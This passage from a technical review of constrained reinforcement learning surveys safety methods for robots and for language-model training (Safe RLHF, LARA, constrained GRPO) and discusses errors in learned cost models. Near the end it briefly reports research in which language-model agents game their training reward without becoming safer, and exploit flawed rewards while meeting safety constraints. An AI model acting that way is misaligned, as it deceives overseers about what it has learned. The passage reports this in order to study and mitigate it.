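$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Primal-dual training has no comparable bound on individual policies, but this one can be too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it allows an excess of 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that subtracts the worst-case error from the limit and so keeps every policy feasible if the first one is, but they rejected it because its steps would be too small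 in practice.

The bound also assumes an exact solution to the local problem. The practical algorithm estimates every quantity from samples and replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations. It then checks the proposed step against the estimates and shortens it if necessary. If the approximate problem has no feasible solution, a recovery step ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. In their tests, this added term made up for almost all of the approximation error.

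CPO also uses multipliers, but it calculates them from scratch at every update, so it does not need past violations to raise them. Achiam and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method that had the same trust-region updates. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a narrower safe area. The robot trained with the primal-dual method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost began to rise faster than its multiplier could. With a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but substantially reduced the reward. CPO kept cost close to the limit on all these tasks, but it did much worse on the harder tasks in Safety Gym.

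### Lyapunov constraints

A limit on a whole episode does not tell the agent what it may do in a particular state. Chow and colleagues divide the limit into a budget for each state, using an idea from control theory. A Lyapunov function there is like a store of energy that a stable system never increases. In a CMDP, it is a function $B(s)$ giving the cost that the agent may still incur from state $s$ onwards. It equals zero at the end of the episode and at most $d$ at the start. A policy respects the budget if, in every state,

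$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[c(s,a) + B(s')\bigr] \le B(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent's expected cost now, plus the budget it passes on, must not exceed the budget it has. Adding up these inequalities over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most $B$ at the start, and therefore at most $d$.

The designer needs a feasible baseline policy to construct the budget. The budget at each state is the baseline's expected future cost plus a share of the allowance the baseline leaves unused. Suppose the courier makes ten deliveries a day under a limit of 2 on the day's expected cost, and the baseline goes fast with probability 0.1 each time. The baseline's expected cost is 1, which leaves an allowance of 1, or 0.1 per delivery. With $h$ deliveries left, the budget is $0.2h$, so the courier may go fast with probability up to 0.2 on each. The improved policy then becomes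 the baseline for the next update.

Every policy in this sequence is feasible, but the final one may earn much less reward than the best feasible policy. Suppose one of the ten fast deliveries earns 10 and the others earn 1 each. The best feasible policy always goes fast on the valuable delivery and uses the remaining cost of 1 on the others, for an expected reward of 11. The even budget makes the probability of going fast 0.2 on every delivery, for an expected reward of 3.8. The new baseline has no unused allowance, so the next update cannot move any budget to the valuable delivery. Chow and colleagues prove that their method finds the optimum if the baseline is close enough to it, but they acknowledge that this condition is hard to check because the optimal policy is unknown.

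Their original method assumes a finite number of actions. For robots with continuous actions, the follow-up by Chow and colleagues projects either the policy's parameters or each proposed action onto the set that satisfies the Lyapunov constraints. Unlike CPO, it can learn from data that older policies collected. Its safety guarantee does not account for errors in the neural networks that estimate the budgets, so the algorithm tries to limit their effect with a safeguard update that reduces cost, much like CPO's recovery step. Chow and colleagues tested the approach in simulation and on a real indoor robot, and reported a better balance between performance and constraint satisfaction than with CPO or the Lagrangian method.

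Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, avoid the separate problem of constructing a budget. They train one critic to predict future cost and another to estimate the cost so far, and constrain the sum in every state. If the current policy is feasible, the next one is too, provided that the action probabilities in each state change by at most

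$$\frac{d - J_C(\pi_k)}{2\,c_{\max}\,T^2}$$

for episodes of $T$ steps with costs of at most $c_{\max}$ per step. For 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and a slack of 5, the largest permitted change is 0.00025. The permitted change also shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the limit.

### Filters, shields and barrier functions

A filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Even an untrained or badly trained policy then causes no harm, as long as the filter classifies actions correctly.

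Looking one step ahead is often not enough to keep an agent safe. A tightrope walker who has lost balance is unharmed for a moment but has no safe action left. Roderick and colleagues therefore define a safe set of state-action pairs in which no pair is itself dangerous and every state that can follow has at least one action in the set. An agent that starts inside the set and takes only actions from it never reaches a state where every action is dangerous. A shield is a filter that keeps the agent's actions within such a set.

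If the possible transitions are known, the designer can find the set by working backwards from the last step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines safe actions this way. At the last step, an action is safe if its cost is within the limit. At each earlier step, its cost must be within the limit and it must lead only to states that have a safe action. An action is therefore unsafe if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a state with no safe action.

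When the transitions are uncertain, the agent can start with a small safe set and expand it. Roderick and colleagues add an action only when the agent can show that it is safe and that a safe way back exists, which prevents the agent from getting stuck in a safe but useless region. Their agent aims for the most promising path and, until it can show that the path is safe, tries similar actions that it already knows to be safe. Finding the best exploration policy under such a rule can take a great deal of computation. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proves that restricting the agent to guaranteed-safe policies is NP-hard, and instead searches a smaller set of them that may leave out the best.

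A control barrier function plays a similar role for continuous motion. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative wherever the system can still be kept safe. The filter accepts an action only if

$$h(\text{next state}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{current state}),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the system may approach the boundary but not cross it. For a car driving towards a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 10 metres per second and a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the wall is 15 metres away, $h = 5$. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half that deceleration, the car needs 20 metres. The filter still calculates $h = 5$, although a collision is already unavoidable.

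A safety layer is a filter that makes the smallest change needed to satisfy a predicted limit. Satija and colleagues describe an earlier version by Gal Dalal and colleagues and adapt it to limits on total cost. If the predicted cost of action $a$ is above the permitted level by $e$, and $g$ is the gradient of predicted cost with respect to the action, the corrected action is

$$a - \frac{[e]_+}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

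For example, if a robot's predicted cost is 0.3 over the limit and rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of speed, the layer reduces its speed by 0.6. The fraction in the formula is a Lagrange multiplier for this one decision, and the layer calculates it before the robot acts. The correction is only as accurate as the learned cost prediction, which is least reliable for actions the robot has rarely tried.

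### Falling back on a known safe policy

If the limit applies to expected cost, an agent can try a policy that may be unsafe, provided that it runs a safe one often enough. Suppose the designer knows a safe policy whose expected cost is at most $\beta$, where $\beta < d$. The agent wants to try a new policy, and the data so far shows only that its cost is at most $w$, where $w > d$. As in the earlier repair of a policy that overshoots the limit, the agent picks the safe policy with probability $m$ at the start of each episode and the new one otherwise. The expected cost is then at most $m\beta + (1-m)w$, which equals the limit when

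$$m = \frac{w-d}{w-\beta}.$$

For example, a courier might have a cost limit of 0.2 and a safe policy whose cost is at most 0.05. A new route has a true cost of 0.1, but at first the courier knows only that it is at most 1.

| Upper bound on the new route's cost | Probability of the safe policy | Probability of the new route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.2 or less | 0% | 100% |

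The courier collects data on the new route throughout, so the bound falls and the safe policy becomes unnecessary. If the route had had a cost of 1, the courier would still have taken it in 16 per cent of the early episodes, and each of those episodes would have cost five times the limit. The guarantee covers the average over the random choice, so this method is unsuitable when a single bad episode is unacceptable.

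A safe policy with little slack slows learning. If its cost could be as high as 0.19, the courier can try the new route only about once in 81 episodes. Zuo and Stradi (2026) address this problem in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* with an algorithm called MA-OPS. It searches for a safe policy with more slack, mixing each policy it tries with the given safe policy in the proportions above so that the search is also feasible. Once it finds a policy with at least half of the largest possible slack, it uses that policy as the new fallback.

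In the table below, $\sigma_0$ is the slack of the known safe policy and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest slack of any policy. Regret is how much less total reward the agent earns over $T$ episodes than the best feasible policy would. Zuo and Stradi compare MA-OPS with three algorithms from 2025: DOPE+, S-OPS and CV-OPS. They also prove a better bound for S-OPS, and the table uses that bound.

| Algorithm | Starts with a safe policy | Order of regret | Total positive-part violation |
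|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ | Yes | $\sqrt{T}/\sigma_0 + 1/\sigma_0^2$ | 0 |
| S-OPS | Yes | $\sqrt{T}/\sigma_0$ | 0 |
| MA-OPS | Yes | $\sqrt{T}/\sigma_{\max} + 1/(\sigma_0\sigma_{\max})$ | 0 |
| CV-OPS | No | $\sqrt{T}/\min(\sigma_{\max},\sigma_{\max}^2) + 1/\sigma_{\max}^4$ | order $1/\sigma_{\max}^4$ |

With $\sigma_0 = 0.01$, $\sigma_{\max} = 0.2$ and a million episodes, the expressions give about 100,000 for S-OPS and 5,500 for MA-OPS. They leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the problem size, so only the comparison is meaningful.

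Zero violation here means that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of the run. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed cost distribution, and a correct bound on the safe policy's cost. MA-OPS allows the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on the order of the MA-OPS bound in $T$ and the two slacks. Part of their proof makes the two-cities argument quantitative, using two environments that differ only in which of two rewarding actions is safer. A policy that is feasible in both environments can give these actions a total probability of only about $\sigma_0/\sigma_{\max}$. The agent therefore needs many episodes to tell the environments apart, and it loses reward in each episode.

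An algorithm with no safe policy to start from can confine its violations to an initial phase. CV-OPS does this, and so does the algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which first estimates a safe policy and then has no more violations. The total violation is then at most the length of the first phase times the largest possible violation per episode.

An agent can also switch to the safe policy partway through an episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called SOOPER that does this. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. Suppose the courier has ten deliveries and a limit of 2.2 for the day, and the pessimistic estimate for the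 slow route is 0.05 per delivery. The courier can go fast once, for an estimated total of 1.45, but not twice, because the total would be 2.4. Once more data has lowered the slow-route estimate to 0.01, the total for two fast deliveries is 2.08, so the courier may go fast twice.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps expected cost within the limit in every episode and its average loss of reward per episode goes to zero. They assume that the environment changes smoothly, that the designer knows how smoothly, and that the learned model's error estimates are correct. The theorem does not cover the version they tested, which uses the disagreement between several neural networks as its error estimate. That version still stayed within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks where the safe starting policy came from an inaccurate simulator. They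 then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its limit and ended with about twice the reward of the safe policy it started from.

### Tightening the limit

Another way to allow for errors is to aim for a cost below the real limit. A log-barrier method does this by maximising

$$J_R(\pi) + \eta\,\log\bigl(d - J_C(\pi)\bigr),$$

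where $\eta$ is now the weight of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit. For the courier, the best policy is $p = 0.2 - \eta$, so $\eta = 0.02$ gives $p = 0.18$. The barrier puts a price of $\eta/(d - J_C)$ on each unit of cost, which at that policy is 1, the optimal multiplier. The Lagrangian method can reach this price only after a series of violations, but the barrier calculates it from the remaining slack, so the price rises before the courier reaches the limit.

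The logarithm is undefined above the limit, so the first policy must be feasible, and each update must be small enough to keep the next policy feasible. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the step size so that no update removes more than half of a cautious estimate of the slack. The algorithm learns by running slightly altered versions of the current policy, and its theorem guarantees that these also keep a safety margin. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - T\delta$ over $T$ updates. For 99 per cent confidence over a million updates, $\delta$ must be $10^{-8}$, and each update needs enough data to support that level of certainty.

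Some "zero violation" results apply only to the final policy, not to the policies run during training. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, tighten the limit inside a primal-dual algorithm and prove that its final policy is feasible with high probability. For the policies run during training, they bound only the signed violation. Requiring the final policy to be feasible, rather than allowing a small violation, multiplies the number of episodes in their bounds by $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $H$ is the episode length and $\zeta$ is the largest slack of any policy. For ten steps and a slack of 1, the factor is 100.

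Limits on each step remain the hardest to satisfy while learning. Zuo and colleagues study an agent that knows no safe policy and must keep the mean cost of every action under a threshold, so a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one. Their algorithm avoids an action once the data shows it is unsafe. The total violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes in the worst case, and much more slowly if every unsafe action's mean cost exceeds the threshold by a clear margin. Earlier methods for this kind of limit could reach zero violation only if they were given a set of actions already known to be safe.

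### How the methods compare

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | What the guarantee covers | Main loss of reward | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Almost none | Expected cost, in the limit or on average | Swings in the multiplier | Little more than ordinary training |
| CPO | A feasible first policy | Expected cost of each policy, up to a loose bound | Small steps | A constrained problem and a step-size search at each update |
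| Lyapunov | A feasible baseline | Expected cost of each policy, if cost estimates are exact | Budget that the agent cannot move to where it is most useful | A linear programme or projection at each update |
| Filter or shield | A model of which actions are dangerous | Every action, if the model is correct | Harmless actions that the filter blocks | A safe set to compute in advance, then a check at each step |
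| Safe-policy mixing | A safe policy and a bound on its cost | Expected cost in every episode, with high probability | Episodes spent on the safe policy | Optimisation over all plausible models |
| Log barrier | A feasible first policy with slack | Expected cost of each policy, with high probability | The margin below the limit | Many episodes per update |

Only a filter or shield protects against a single disastrous action, but it also needs the most detailed knowledge. The other methods need less because they constrain an average. Of these, CPO is the easiest to use with large neural networks, but its guarantee is the weakest. The mixing algorithms have the most precise guarantees for expected cost, but only for problems small enough to store in tables.

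### Combining them with a multiplier

A designer can train a safe policy with the Lagrangian method where violations are harmless, then use one of the other methods in the real environment. Wendl and colleagues did this on a Safety Gym navigation task, training a cautious policy with a primal-dual method on two million recorded steps and then using it as SOOPER's fallback during live training. The early violations from primal-dual training occurred only in a learned model. Liu and colleagues also run the primal-dual updates inside a learned model. In the real environment, their agent follows a mixture of the resulting policies, so the swings between updates partly average out before they can cause harm.

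A filter can also protect an agent that is still learning its multiplier, but it may hide the violations that would raise the multiplier. Suppose a filter allows at most one fast delivery in five. The courier's measured cost never exceeds 0.2, so the multiplier stays at zero and the courier learns to propose the fast route every time. If the operator later removes the filter, the courier always goes fast. Counting the cost of every action the agent proposes, including those the filter blocks, avoids this. SOOPER deals with a related problem by ending a simulated episode whenever the safe policy would take over, and crediting the agent only with a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn. The agent then has a reason to avoid the fallback when it could earn more without it.

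Tightening the limit used in training can make the multiplier rise before the policy breaks the real limit. Suppose the real limit is 0.2 but the multiplier's update uses 0.1, and the courier starts with $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$. Any cost between 0.1 and 0.2 then raises the multiplier without breaking the real limit. In the continuous-time equations for the courier, $p$ peaks at exactly 0.2 if the multiplier learns 100 times as fast as the policy, and at a lower value if it learns faster still. At these rates the courier never breaks the real limit, but it goes fast only 10 per cent of the time on average and earns half the reward that the real limit would allow. The designer also has to know a safe starting policy and how quickly cost responds to each update.

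## Constraints in language-model training

Developers usually want a language model to be helpful but not to assist with serious harm. These aims can conflict, so some researchers treat harm as a cost with a limit and learn a multiplier for it. This is easier than in robotics because few people see the model's outputs during training, and because a standard part of language-model training removes the tie between policies in the courier example. The main new difficulty is that a neural network computes the cost and can be wrong.

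### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that already follows instructions. People compare pairs of its responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward comes after the last token.

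*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied a Lagrangian method to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and a single ranking forces annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm. The paper's annotators therefore ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

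The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which fixed zero as the boundary, so that harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. They limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. PPO-Lagrangian then trained the model with a modified multiplier update:

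$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\hat J_C - d).$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive but makes it change slowly when it is small. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an average excess of 5 raises $\lambda$ by about 5 per cent when $\lambda = 1$, but by only about 0.5 per cent when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Three rounds of Safe RLHF training on the open model Alpaca-7B cut the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier was not the only cause of these improvements, because each round also added annotations, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test of the learned multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the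 expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still not as well as Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

Later methods modified the basic design of Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that also process images. Unlike Safe RLHF, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) guarantees that the trained model meets the expected-cost limit with high probability.

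### Why the final model matters most

Harmful text that a model produces during fine-tuning usually reaches no user, although annotators read some of it, and Dai and colleagues held regular meetings to help theirs cope with the stress. Violations during training therefore matter much less than they do for a robot on real streets, unless the model acts on real systems while it learns. The guarantee has to hold for the final model, and a bound on the average violation over training does not ensure that.

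Most RLHF methods also subtract from the reward a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty helps to preserve the quality of the writing and discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. It also makes the best policy unique for each multiplier. With $r$ and $c$ for the reward and cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$, this policy is

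$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference policy goes fast half the time, this is the same formula that the entropy bonus gave for the courier.

As with the entropy bonus, the policy can still be very sensitive to the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two responses, where the rewarding one may have a probability of at most 0.3. With a reference probability of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.05$, a multiplier of 1 gives that response a probability of exactly 0.3, but a multiplier of 0.95 raises it to 0.54.

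### Finding the multiplier without training

Because the formula gives the best policy for every $\lambda$, the dual function also has an explicit form. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive it as

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Bigr] + \lambda d.$$

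The dual function depends only on responses from the reference model, so a developer can estimate it from a sample of prompts without further training. Because the function is convex, a binary search can then find the multiplier at which cost equals the limit.

The method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. In the simplest version, the model writes several candidate responses to each prompt, and LARA returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $c$ is its cost. For the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave $\lambda = 0.6$. With this value, a response with reward 3 and cost 2 scores 1.8 and loses to one with reward 2 and cost 0, which scores 2.

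Picking the best candidate only approximates sampling from $\pi_\lambda$, so the limit might not hold exactly. In the experiments, average cost exceeded the limit at multipliers below the calibrated one and met it at multipliers above. Chittepu and colleagues' bound on the calibration error is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$ and multipliers up to 2, one of its terms falls below 0.1 only with more than 600 billion sampled responses per prompt.

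On 1,024 test prompts, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes a model directly on preference data, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance of the two. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, LARA's results hardly changed whether $\lambda$ was $0$, $0.6$ or $2$. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned evaluators. This is plausible, but the learned evaluators may respond to differences that matter little to readers.

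### Optimistic updates

Safe RLHF has no last-iterate guarantee even with the KL penalty, because the Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier. Li and colleagues address this with optimistic updates, which also stabilised ReLOAD. Each round first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to make the actual updates. If the algorithm can set the probability of every response directly, its iterates satisfy

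$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)\bigr] + \|\lambda^*-\lambda_t\|^2 \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The policy therefore approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. The theorem assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response at least some probability $p_{\min}$.

For neural networks, the bound has an extra term of up to $2/(1-\rho)$ times an error from each update. With $\rho = 0.99$, the factor is 200, and further training does not remove the term. The error also depends on $p_{\min}$, which is extremely small for long responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, some 100-token response must have a probability of at most about $10^{-450}$.

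In the two-response example, ordinary updates diverged and optimistic ones converged. Li and colleagues also tested the method on Alpaca-7B, but made only the multiplier's update optimistic and trained the policy with ordinary PPO-style updates. They chose step sizes to destabilise the ordinary method, with the multiplier's at least 12 times and the policy's about five times as large as in Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the constraint, while the ordinary one became less safe. This shows that the optimistic method tolerates large step sizes, but not that it improves on a well-tuned ordinary method.

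### Constrained GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for fine-tuning language models, needs no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a constraint, the designer can combine reward and cost before this step or after it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
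\text{combine first:}\quad & A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S}, \qquad S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \lambda C_i,\\
\text{normalise first:}\quad & A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Bars denote group means, $\sigma$ denotes a standard deviation, and the weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda$ sum to 1. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) recommends normalising reward and cost before combining them. If they are combined first, $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, so changing one also changes the influence of the others. Within a single group, dividing by $\sigma_S$ affects only the size of the update. Across a batch, however, prompts with a small $\sigma_S$ gain weight, which can shift the balance between reward and cost.

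Normalising first also causes distortion, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. If each violation has a cost of 1 and a group has 16 responses, the standard deviation of cost is 0.24 when one response violates the constraint and 0.5 when eight do, so a violation counts about twice as much in the first group. The multiplier is therefore no longer a fixed weight on each unit of cost. It can still rise until the violation rate meets the limit, but the resulting policy may not be the best feasible one. In both versions, if all 16 responses violate the constraint, their costs are equal, so the prompt provides no pressure towards safety at any multiplier.

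In a gridworld with 1 per cent limits on touching lava and running low on battery, combining before normalising kept both violation rates near zero. Normalising before combining let the rates rise towards the limits, as intended, and gave more consistent results across five runs.

Girgis and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a 99 per cent target for each of three safety rules. The table shows results on difficult test scenes. The first three result columns and the first overall score are for real scenes.

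| Method | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Best fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| GRPO, combine first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, normalise first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

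All four fixed-weight versions scored below the starting model overall. Normalising first worked best on real scenes and PPO-Lagrangian worked best on synthetic ones, but no method reached 99 per cent on collisions or drivable area. So a model trained under a constraint may still violate it on harder inputs.

In a test on school mathematics problems, the reward favoured short answers and the constraints covered correctness and format. With a 7-billion-parameter model, normalising first gave 88.7 per cent correct answers, averaging 257 tokens. PPO-Lagrangian got 89.1 per cent right with an average of 328 tokens, while GDPO, which has no learned multipliers, averaged 127 tokens but got 76.8 per cent right. With a 3-billion-parameter model, normalising first got 80.2 per cent right, compared with 64.2 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separate normalisation to train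 robot-control models on episodes generated by a learned world model.

### A safe average can hide unsafe answers

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. The signed violation similarly lets training rounds below the limit offset rounds above it.

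Their method, RePO, counts only the positive part of each response's cost. Its multiplier can never fall, so they cap it.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Judged safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

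Both Safe RLHF models were well within the limit on average, yet 9 per cent of one model's responses and 23 per cent of the other's exceeded it. The safety rates from GPT-4's evaluation are much lower, but they are not directly comparable because GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts.

A cost of 0 or 1 per response, as in Constrained GRPO, also prevents large offsets and makes the limit a maximum violation rate. But even a 1 per cent limit would allow a model to answer every request about a particular weapon if such requests made up less than 1 per cent of the prompts. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs relative to that of a reference model. Its models gave more harmless responses than Safe RLHF's, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and were about as helpful.

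### When the cost model is wrong

A model can satisfy any of these constraints and still be unsafe if the cost model is wrong. Dai and colleagues report that their cost models matched annotators' safety labels for 85 to 96 per cent of test responses, but identified the more harmful of two responses only 70 to 76 per cent of the time.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger errors. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. For example, it flagged a response telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to words such as "dangerous" even when they appear in a refusal. This result is hard to reconcile with the one from Peng and colleagues, whose Safe RLHF cost model put 91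 per cent of one model's responses within the limit. The prompts differed, and the versions of the models may have too. A cost model's accuracy on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy on another.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the training objective. They argue that because $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, the comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero. However, *Safe RLHF* uses an objective that repeats both responses' labels in every comparison. If the model can fit each score freely, the labels then pull the highest-scoring safe response down at least as strongly as comparisons with other safe responses push it up. The flaw they describe would arise only if each label counted once.

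False alarms from the cost model raise the multiplier and make the language model less helpful than it needs to be, but missed harms are more dangerous. If the cost model misses half of all harmful responses, a measured violation rate of 1 per cent means a true rate of 2 per cent. Training can widen this gap, because a harmful response that the cost model misses receives its full reward with no penalty. Raising the multiplier increases the penalty only for harms that the cost model detects.

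Research on rewards shows that this risk is real. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can fit the preference data well and still be a poor target for optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training on an observed reward reliably increased that reward but did not improve performance on a hidden safety measure, and sometimes worsened it.

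Even a perfect cost model would not solve the whole problem, because an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes. *IR³* (2026) proposes several remedies, one of which uses a learned multiplier to limit the part of the reward that comes from such exploitation. That remedy depends on another learned model to identify that part correctly.

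### Constraints or fixed weights

The usual argument for a constraint is that a limit is easier to specify than a weight, and this also applies to language models. In the mathematics test, which had no limit, the model's answers became shorter but less often correct.

The KL penalty weakens the case for adjusting the multiplier throughout training. It makes the best policy at each $\lambda$ unique, so a fixed weight equal to $\lambda^*$ has the same best policy as the constrained problem. Safe RLHF beat all seven fixed weights, but those weights were widely spaced, and a weight between 1 and 2 might have done as well. LARA still lets the user specify a limit, but it holds the multiplier fixed after a short search.

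Pandit and colleagues prefer a fixed penalty on only the excess over the limit, $J_R - \lambda\,[J_C - d]_+$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ ensures that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. For a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed excess of 0.01, that bound is 100. In practice they tried several weights and used a moderate one, so some tuning remained. The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum, which training may not reach.

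Human judges found the response from Pandit and colleagues' model more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and less harmless in 455. But the researchers had also replaced the cost model, so the result does not show which change helped. All the language-model experiments described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They do not establish how well a learned cost model would hold up when a much more capable language model is optimised against it.

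## What follows for robots, infrastructure and other real systems

The harm from a Lagrangian agent's constraint violations depends on where the agent learns. Early violations in a simulator hurt nobody, but the finished policy may still exceed its limit in the real world. If the agent learns on a live system, its early violations happen there and can do harm. An agent that keeps learning after release can also commit new violations when conditions change.

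### Training in a simulator

Engineers usually freeze a policy after simulated training and copy it to the machine. By then the multiplier has brought the expected cost close to the limit, but only in the simulator. If the fast route costs 1 in the courier's simulator and 1.5 on real streets, a courier that learns to go fast with probability 0.2 has a real expected cost of 0.3, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. The error persists because the multiplier can no longer change the frozen policy.

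The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training. The limit then applies to the average over the variations. If the fast route has a cost of 0.5 in half the variations and 1.5 in the other half, a courier who takes it with probability 0.2 meets the limit on average but exceeds it on streets that resemble the higher-cost half.

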